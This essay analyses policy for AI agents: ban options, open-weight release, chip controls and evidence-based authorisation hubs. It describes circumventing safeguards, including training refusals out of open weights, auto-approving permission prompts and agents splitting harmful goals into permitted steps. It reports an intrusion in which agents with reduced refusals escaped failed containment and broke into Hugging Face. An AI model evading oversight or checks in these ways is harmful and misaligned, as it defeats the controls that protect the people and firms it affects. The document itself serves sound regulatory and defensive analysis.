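Researchers have tried to build limits that survive retraining. Özcan and colleagues describe three methods as promising but early-stage. TAR adds defences meant to resist removal, Deep-Lock encrypts the parameters so that only someone with a key can modify the model, and unlearning tries to erase particular knowledge from a trained model. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) found that some defences that had looked strong in their inventors' tests, including TAR, failed after small changes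 to the attack.

One of the better results comes from leaving knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, which was more than ten times better than earlier methods, and they lost no unrelated abilities that the tests could detect. But they could still use the missing information if it appeared in the prompt, and agents usually have search tools that could put it there.

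None of this work tries to remove the ability to act as an agent, which would be much harder. Text about biological weapons is a small and fairly recognisable part of a model's training data. Acting as an agent means reading a record of what has happened so far and choosing a sensible next step. A model needs the same skills to follow instructions, plan and write code, so removing them would leave a model hardly worth releasing. AutoGPT ran on GPT-4 in 2023, before developers trained their models heavily for agent work.

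A developer could instead hold back the training that makes a model good at long tasks. Moonshot gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The tasks came from hundreds of fields. Its Agent Arena score rose from 0.9% above the average model to 5.1%, although Moonshot also changed the model's design, which may explain some of the gain. If developers released only versions without this training, others would have to do it themselves, which costs far more than removing a refusal. But Kimi K3 was already a capable agent, and a developer that held back would lose users to its competitors.

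Even a perfectly tamper-resistant model would not enforce human approval, since a scaffold can answer the model's requests for permission automatically.

### The effect on each target

| Target | Power over an agent that uses a closed model | Power if the model is open-weight | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | They can refuse requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model | None after release, but regulators can set conditions beforehand | Copies run on other people's machines |
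| Deployers | They are liable, and a developer or host has records of their account | They are just as liable but can be harder to find | On a home machine, no other company sees the agent's requests |
| Hosts, for the largest models | A licensed host can cut off a customer | Mostly the same | Few people own enough chips |
| Hosts, for models that fit on a home machine | The same, since closed models do not run at home | None | The owner needs no host |
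| Payment companies | They can block or limit the agent's payments | The same | A bank sees a payment, not the model behind it |
| Websites that check identity | They can refuse an agent without a credential | Almost the same | A credential identifies the owner, whatever the model |

Open-weight models weaken payment and identity checks the least. If the repair firm replaces Claude with Gemma 4 on the office computer, its bank will still send a request to the bookkeeper's phone when the agent tries to pay a new supplier. The switch makes two small differences. The firm no longer pays for tokens, so there is no such payment that a payment company could block. And a closed model may refuse to pose as a human visitor, but the owner of an open-weight model can train that refusal away.

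Deployers' legal duties stay the same too, but investigators lose some evidence. An investigator who suspects a hobbyist of using Claude for fraud can ask Anthropic for the account holder's name and recent requests. If the hobbyist runs Gemma 4 at home, the investigator has to find the computer first. A bank's inspectors lose much less, because the bank keeps its own logs and staff rotas whichever model it uses.

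Developers are the target most affected, and they remain important because release is the last point when a rule can reach every copy. Existing rules apply unevenly at that point. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In Epoch AI's data from May, Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models early in the year, was at 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 58% of the threshold, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was at 49%.

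Moonshot's latest model is probably above it. It uses 104 billion parameters at a time and Kimi K2.5 used 32 billion, so if Moonshot trained both on the same amount of text, the new one took about

5.8 × 10²⁴ × 104/32 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Without such designations, the rule covers the open-weight models that only a data centre can run quickly, but not the ones practical for a hobbyist to run.

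The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models for hacking risks, but in August The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the scheme did not cover open-weight models. A company that only published weights might also fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act. Even if the Act covered it, the company could not stop the model from running on other people's computers.

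### Tiered release and download sites

Özcan and colleagues want release to depend on evidence of safety. Public AI safety institutes and outside experts would set thresholds and test models against specific threats. Most models would stay free to download. If a model exceeded the danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers would receive the weights, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox. Some models might never be safe enough for any kind of open release.

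Özcan and colleagues argue that companies now make these decisions inconsistently. In 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is only suggestive, as Özcan and colleagues partly concede, because those benchmarks do not measure the dangers Anthropic flagged.

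Tiered release would suit a limit on dangerous hacking, since an institute can count how many steps of a simulated attack a model completes. It is a poor fit for a ban on unattended agents, because the deployer decides whether an agent runs unattended, and no test of the model before release could predict that decision.

Verified access is also fragile. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a link to them on a public forum. Verified access to a medical database works if it keeps most people out, but a single person who leaks a model's weights can make them available to anyone through file-sharing networks.

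A legislature could require sites that distribute weights to identify downloaders or remove particular models. Hugging Face, the largest such site, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. These requirements would deter casual users and companies with lawyers, but others could turn to alternatives. Chinese developers can publish on domestic platforms. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that platforms such as AtomGit have more than 11 million registered users. Site operators also couldn't know which downloaders intended to supervise their agents.

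Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, defends open release partly on security grounds. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its network, and he says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who heads the safety organisation SaferAI, finds this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its defences in a week the way a ransomware gang can change its methods. Delangue's business depends on open models, but his example is real, and a rule that kept GLM-5.2 from attackers would have needed an exception for Hugging Face to use it in its defence.

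### Rules on chips

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting weights mostly moves the risk somewhere harder to see. Most countries cannot train an advanced model. One study he cites found that only 30 countries had public cloud centres with AI chips, so downloading a model is often the practical way to get one they control locally. Grogan (2026) adds in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding the weights keeps them even if the vendor changes its policy. If rich countries blocked such downloads, Gomes expects people would turn to unofficial copies and foreign hosts, where nobody audits what they do. Weights are also as easy to copy as the encryption software that export controls failed to contain.

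Gomes's evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not that the restrictions made anyone less safe. In one survey, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. The survey concerned public AI tools in general rather than open-weight models, and a rule that many people evade can still reduce harm. Gomes accepts that limits on access can help against extreme dangers, but he argues that without a supervised alternative that benefit may be lost.

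The alternative he favours is control of hardware, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. One proposal, FlexHEG, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules. Gomes suggests starting with three:

- Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a certain size.
- The most capable models would run only on registered installations, so that nobody could secretly start extra copies.
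- Each chip would regularly prove to an authority that it was following the rules, and would lose some of its abilities if it missed a deadline.

The second rule comes closest to controlling agents. It could limit how many copies of a powerful model were running, even if their owners stayed anonymous. But it would not show whether a person supervised any of them, and an ordinary chip would run a downloaded copy without checking any register.

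There will be plenty of ordinary chips, and Gomes expects existing ones to keep working for years. At $25,000 each, the smuggled chips alone would number 6,400, enough to run more than 260 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. China also makes its own. According to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), the company Meituan released a trillion-parameter model in June that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese chips. The newspaper belongs to China's ruling party and is keen to advertise such successes, but if the report is right, an agreement among American chip designers would not be enough. Rules on data-centre chips also would not cover the graphics cards in home computers unless governments extended them to millions of people who play video games.

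Gomes cites warnings that governments might use a remote brake on computing against research or businesses they found inconvenient, and that even allies would hesitate to buy chips another country could switch off. He would require several parties to approve any shutdown, open the logs to outside auditors, and let the powers lapse unless renewed. These safeguards answer the objection in principle, but they require rival governments to share control of a technology they are competing over.

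### What a lag of several months buys

If a government kept all closed models from running unattended, deployers would switch to open-weight ones, which can do what closed models could do some months earlier. If H(t) is the longest task that the best closed model can complete at time t, and L is the lag, then open-weight models can complete tasks of length H(t − L). In the table, H is eight hours today and doubles every four months, and L is six months. The starting point and the doubling time are invented to show the pattern.

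| | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| In 6 months | 23 hours | 8 hours |
| In 12 months | 64 hours | 23 hours |

The ban would deny deployers almost two-thirds of the closed models' range at any moment. But open-weight models would keep improving even if their lag stayed constant, so after six months deployers could do everything the ban stopped on its first day, and after a year nearly three times as much.

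AISI regards this delay as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. For some attacks, that time has already run out. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers can respond by shipping fixes faster, which helps whether or not anyone supervises the attacking agent.

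Open-weight models will keep improving as long as companies have reasons to publish them. Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, so it spreads further than it could on Moonshot's servers alone. Hardware is also getting cheaper, by about 30% a year according to one estimate Gomes cites, so a model that needs a data centre now may later run on machines in an office.

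This supply depends on a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, that produce the strongest open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues note speculation that Beijing might one day restrict such releases to protect its own interests. If it did, the lag would probably grow, but the models already published would keep working and could still handle tasks like paying the repair firm's invoices.

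## Is a partly enforced ban worth having, and would rules on actions work better?

A ban could stop many banks and software companies from running unattended agents, even though no government could stop everyone. Governments already keep many laws that people break every day. Whether a ban would do more good than harm depends largely on who is responsible for the harm agents cause. Some researchers would instead regulate what agents do, whether or not anyone is watching them.

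### The careful obey and the reckless do not

A ban would mostly affect people who already have good reason to be careful, such as the repair firm, because they would obey it and a fraudster would not. It would remove useful agents and stop the firms with the most reason to make unattended agents safer from running them.

Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it revised its policy on pausing its own work. It wrote that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Although Anthropic gains commercially from not pausing and was writing about developers, the argument also applies to deployers.

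A ban that many people break can weaken other laws too. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) presents a mathematical model in which the authorities see few offences themselves and rely on people to report one another. People who are breaking the law do not report others, because they would expose themselves. As more people break the law, fewer people report offences, and breaking it becomes safer. An overly strict law against one activity can also reduce reporting of other offences, because it turns potential witnesses into offenders.

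Their historical example is duelling. Louis XIII of France banned it in 1626, and officers who duelled risked execution. Yet French officers reportedly fought about 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of his successor's reign, with more than 4,000 deaths.

A ban could discourage people who run autonomous agents from reporting harmful ones. Suppose a shopkeeper who leaves OpenClaw running all night notices another agent sending fake invoices to local businesses. To report it, she might have to hand over her own agent's logs, which would show that she had broken the ban. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a similar incentive under Anthropic's old policy. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

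A ban would immediately make many people offenders. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. People were still watching some of those sessions, since experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did.

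### Laws that people break every day

People commit fraud and sell unlicensed medicines daily, yet hardly anyone thinks either should be legal. A seller of unlicensed medicine can't easily advertise, borrow from a bank or list its shares, so it tends to stay small and hard to find. A ban could do the same to companies that sell unattended agents. Investors would avoid a product that a court might shut down, so less money would go into making such agents cheap and easy to use. The ban would slow free scaffolds less, because volunteers can write them without investors.

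A ban would also help settle who pays for harm. A victim must usually prove that the deployer was careless. But in many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the repair firm's agent emailed a customer's bank details to a stranger, the customer would then have to prove that nobody was supervising the agent and that this led to her loss. A court can demand staff rotas and testimony, and unlike an inspector, it has to do so only after something has gone wrong.

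Tax law shows how much partial compliance can be worth. According to figures that Acemoglu and Jackson cite, people evaded about 7% of taxes in Britain in 2011 and 30% in Greece, where the state still collected the other 70%.

### A million hypothetical agents

Each side could be right, depending on how the harm is distributed. In an example with invented numbers, a country has a million unattended agents, 800,000 run by companies and 200,000 by private individuals. Together they cause £100 million of harm a year. A ban removes 90% of the companies' agents and 5% of the private ones, which leaves 270,000.

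In the first column below, every agent causes £100 of harm. In the second, 1,000 bad actors, each a private owner with one agent, cause £90 million of harm, and all the other agents cause £10 million in equal shares. The calculation assumes that the bad actors are as likely to obey the ban as other private owners, which favours the ban.

| | Every agent equally harmful | A few bad actors cause 90% of the harm |
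|---|---|---|
| Harm before the ban | £100 million | £100 million |
| Harm after the ban | £27 million | £88.2 million |
| Harm avoided | £73 million | £11.8 million |
| Benefits lost, at £50 a year for each agent removed | £36.5 million | £36.5 million |
| Net effect | £36.5 million gain | £24.7 million loss |

If bad actors cause a share *s* of the harm, the ban avoids

73 − 68*s* million pounds,

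which equals the lost benefits when *s* is about 54%. Below that share the ban is worth having, and above it the country would do better without one. The result also depends on how useful the agents are. If each were worth only £10 a year to its owner, the ban would pay for itself in both columns.

The ban reduces harm in both cases, so the claim that it would increase harm depends on some further effect, such as the loss of witnesses. In the first column, harm from the remaining agents would have to rise to 3.7 times its level to cancel the reduction. In the second, the remaining bad actors would have to do only about 14% more damage.

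### Which column is closer to the truth?

Critics of a ban would have a strong case if the worst 1% of deployers caused most of the losses and few of them were established firms. To check this, researchers would need to know how much harm each deployer caused, whether the deployer was an identifiable company and whether anyone was supervising the agent. They could get this information from insurance claims, fraud reports and court judgments if those records included it.

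Anthropic's usage figures are only partly reassuring. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But the study covers one developer's customers, and the 73% is probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The study also leaves out tasks that only a few customers perform, so if a few bad actors cause most of the harm, it could miss the cases that matter.

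Compulsory incident reports will help only a little. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but that the scope of this duty is uncertain. Developers also seldom know whether a deployer's staff were watching the agent.

The best-documented serious case, the intrusion at Hugging Face, does not fit the critics' argument. OpenAI's agents took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that OpenAI had told the system to attempt advanced hacking, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed. One case is weak evidence of how harm is distributed, but it is a good reason not to assume that established companies are the careful ones. Companies like OpenAI would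 also probably obey a ban.

### Evidence before a payment

An action rule requires proof of authority for a particular kind of act, whether a person or an AI performs it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) bases such a scheme on how institutions already treat doctors and financial officers. For example, a prescription for a controlled drug requires a valid licence and a check for dangerous interactions, but nobody monitors the doctor's thoughts.

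At the centre is a "hub", a program that controls certain high-risk acts. The agent can plan however it likes, but it has no power to perform those acts itself. It has to bring the hub signed evidence from independent sources. The paper's own examples are prescribing drugs and releasing software. For the repair firm's £840 payment, the scheme could work like this:

1. **Request.** The agent tells the hub which supplier it wants to pay and how much. The hub returns a random identifier and a list of the evidence it needs.
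2. **Evidence.** The agent takes the identifier to three sources. An accounting service confirms that the firm has an unpaid order for £840, a delivery company confirms that the parts arrived, and the supplier's bank confirms that the account belongs to the supplier. Each signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time, perhaps five minutes away.
3. **Decision.** The hub checks that the signatures are genuine, that every answer carries the right identifier, and that none has expired or is missing. It then combines the facts and applies a fixed rule. Unless the rule permits the payment, the hub refuses it.
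4. **Payment.** The hub pays the supplier or gives the agent a token that works for this payment only. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

In simplified form, the rule might be:

```
permit pay_supplier when
    order_unpaid == true and
    payment <= order_amount and
    goods_delivered == true and
    account_name_matches == true
```

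If the agent gets stuck and tries to pay the invoice again, the hub blocks the payment because the accounting service no longer reports the order as unpaid. A fraudster's invoice with a different bank account fails the name check. Like a broker's limits on trading programs, the rule works whether or not the bookkeeper is awake. If a legislature wanted a person to decide about new suppliers, the rule could also require the bookkeeper's signed approval as evidence.

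The scheme would also interrupt agents much less than a rule that people approve every action. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 1,000 actions overnight would need evidence for about eight of them. But that figure comes largely from programming, and an agent that pays bills and writes to customers would probably need it more often.

### Who would do the checking?

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges the scheme's weaknesses. The hub can confirm that the delivery company signed a statement, but not that the parts are in the workshop. Somebody must decide which acts are dangerous enough to need evidence, and a badly written rule would let bad payments through. Facts can also change between the check and the payment. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) warns of a related problem, in which the agent's act changes after it is approved. For example, the bookkeeper might approve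 £840 for a known supplier, and the agent might then substitute a new account number. The evidence therefore has to specify the exact payment, including the account.

The greatest difficulty is persuading institutions to take part. The firm can bypass the hub by giving its agent the bank password, unless the bank refuses payments made outside the hub. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working demonstration, but *Before the Tool Call* (2026) found no standard way to authorise each agent action before it runs. It cites an industry study in which 90% of government organisations lacked controls that restrict an agent to an approved purpose.

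Payments are also an easy case, because banks and delivery companies already keep the relevant records. An email to a customer, which Anthropic gives as an example of an irreversible act, is a harder case, because no obvious authority could certify that a particular person should receive it.

### A licence to compute

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes limiting how much an agent can do in total. Chips would run an agent only under a signed licence that specifies the model, a computing budget and an expiry date. The agent would stop when it used up the budget or the licence expired.

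The people whom the agent affects decide whether it gets a licence. Suppose a town uses an agent to allocate electricity on its local grid. Verified residents receive an allowance of special credits, which they can spend to support the agent or to stop it. For each side, the scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total, so that broad support counts for more than wealth. Five supporters who spend 4 credits each produce

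(5 × √4)² = 100,

while one objector who spends 36 produces (√36)² = 36. The supporters win, although they spent only 20 credits between them. They must also reach a minimum level of support and beat the objectors by a set margin, which is at least as large for starting an agent as for letting it continue.

More support brings a larger computing budget, up to a safety limit based on outside evaluations. The deployer also posts a bond, which goes to objectors the agent has harmed. In return, the deployer's liability cannot exceed the bond as long as the agent stays within its licence.

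Chandra and colleagues say the idea suits only agents that serve a definable community and whose mistakes people can reverse. They consider personal assistants a poor fit because each has a single owner and so no community to vote on it. They also exclude weapons and other irreversible uses, where the safety ceiling has to apply instead. A chip can record how much computing an agent used but not whether it hurt anyone, so the scheme needs an auditor or court that people trust. Their main unsolved problem is that a capable agent might manipulate the people who vote on it.

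The repair firm's agent would therefore fall outside the scheme, and a hobbyist could avoid it by using an ordinary chip. But one advantage of a computing budget over the hub is that it limits everything an agent does, including acts nobody thought to designate as dangerous.

### Harm built from permitted acts

Harm can build up from small acts that are each allowed. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the hub would not stop an agent that divided a harmful goal into steps that were each legitimate. DeBardeleben describes how an agent's authority can broaden a little at a time while its owners lose sight of what it is doing, and recommends that a separate auditor review the whole sequence. Many agents can also cause harm together. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that widespread agents could cause problems for regulators even if no individual agent did anything harmful. For example, if thousands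 of agents each sent a polite complaint to the same council every night, its staff could not read them all.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) makes this the main argument for limiting autonomy itself. Osogami worries about disasters as serious as human extinction and proposes a cap on how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person. Regulators would raise the cap from T − 1 actions to T only with good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk.

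The Hugging Face intrusion shows why counting actions would be difficult. If the roughly 700 agents took all 17,600 actions, they averaged about 25 each, so a cap of 50 per agent might have stopped very few of them. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but this relies on the agents reporting to one another or to a central controller. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by accident, and he accepts that malicious owners would evade the cap.

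Human approval does not automatically solve the problem either. A bookkeeper who reads everything she approves can still miss the pattern if, like the hub, she sees one reasonable step at a time. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewing an autonomous system's conduct afterwards is a poor way to manage risk. This supports controls that work before the system acts, whether they are people or hubs.

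| Case | Ban on unattended agents | Action rules |
|---|---|---|
| An agent pays the same invoice twice overnight | The bookkeeper may notice, if the firm obeys | The hub refuses the second payment |
| A fraudster sends 10,000 emails | The fraudster ignores the ban | No effect unless email providers take part |
| An agent breaks into another company | An obedient deployer may stop it in time | The agent never asks the hub |
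| Small permitted acts add up to harm | An attentive person may see the pattern | The hub permits each act |
| Firms stop assigning anyone to watch agents | The ban slows the change | No effect, or the change speeds up |

### Slowing a habit

Rules on actions could make unattended agents more common. If the hub prevents the most expensive mistakes, insurers will be more willing to cover firms that leave their agents unsupervised, and the repair firm will have less reason to pay somebody to watch. Any one firm may benefit from this, but once most firms have reassigned or dismissed the people who understood the work, they can't quickly return to supervision if agents turn out to be more dangerous than expected.

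A ban could delay that point even if many individuals ignored it. Vendors would sell agents with approvals switched on, and large employers would keep staff who knew how to check the agents. Osogami says he intends to slow the growth of autonomy. Rules on actions cannot do this because they are designed not to limit autonomy.

Timing and pace would affect whether a ban worked. Acemoglu and Jackson's *Social norms and enforcement laws* presents a model in which people take their idea of normal behaviour from those who came before them. In the model, an abrupt ban on something common causes widespread lawbreaking, while gradual tightening can change what people regard as normal. The paper gives the example of smoking rules, which began with public places such as restaurants and later reached private offices. A government could similarly start with the default settings of commercial products,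 then cover large firms, but it could not count on the first step leading to the next. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a forum post that reviews the question, found mixed evidence on whether weak rules make people more willing to accept strong ones.

The comparison with smoking is also imperfect, because anyone in a restaurant can smell a cigarette and complain, but usually only a firm's own staff know that its agent is running unattended. A ban would therefore do more to change habits in companies than among people who run agents alone at home.
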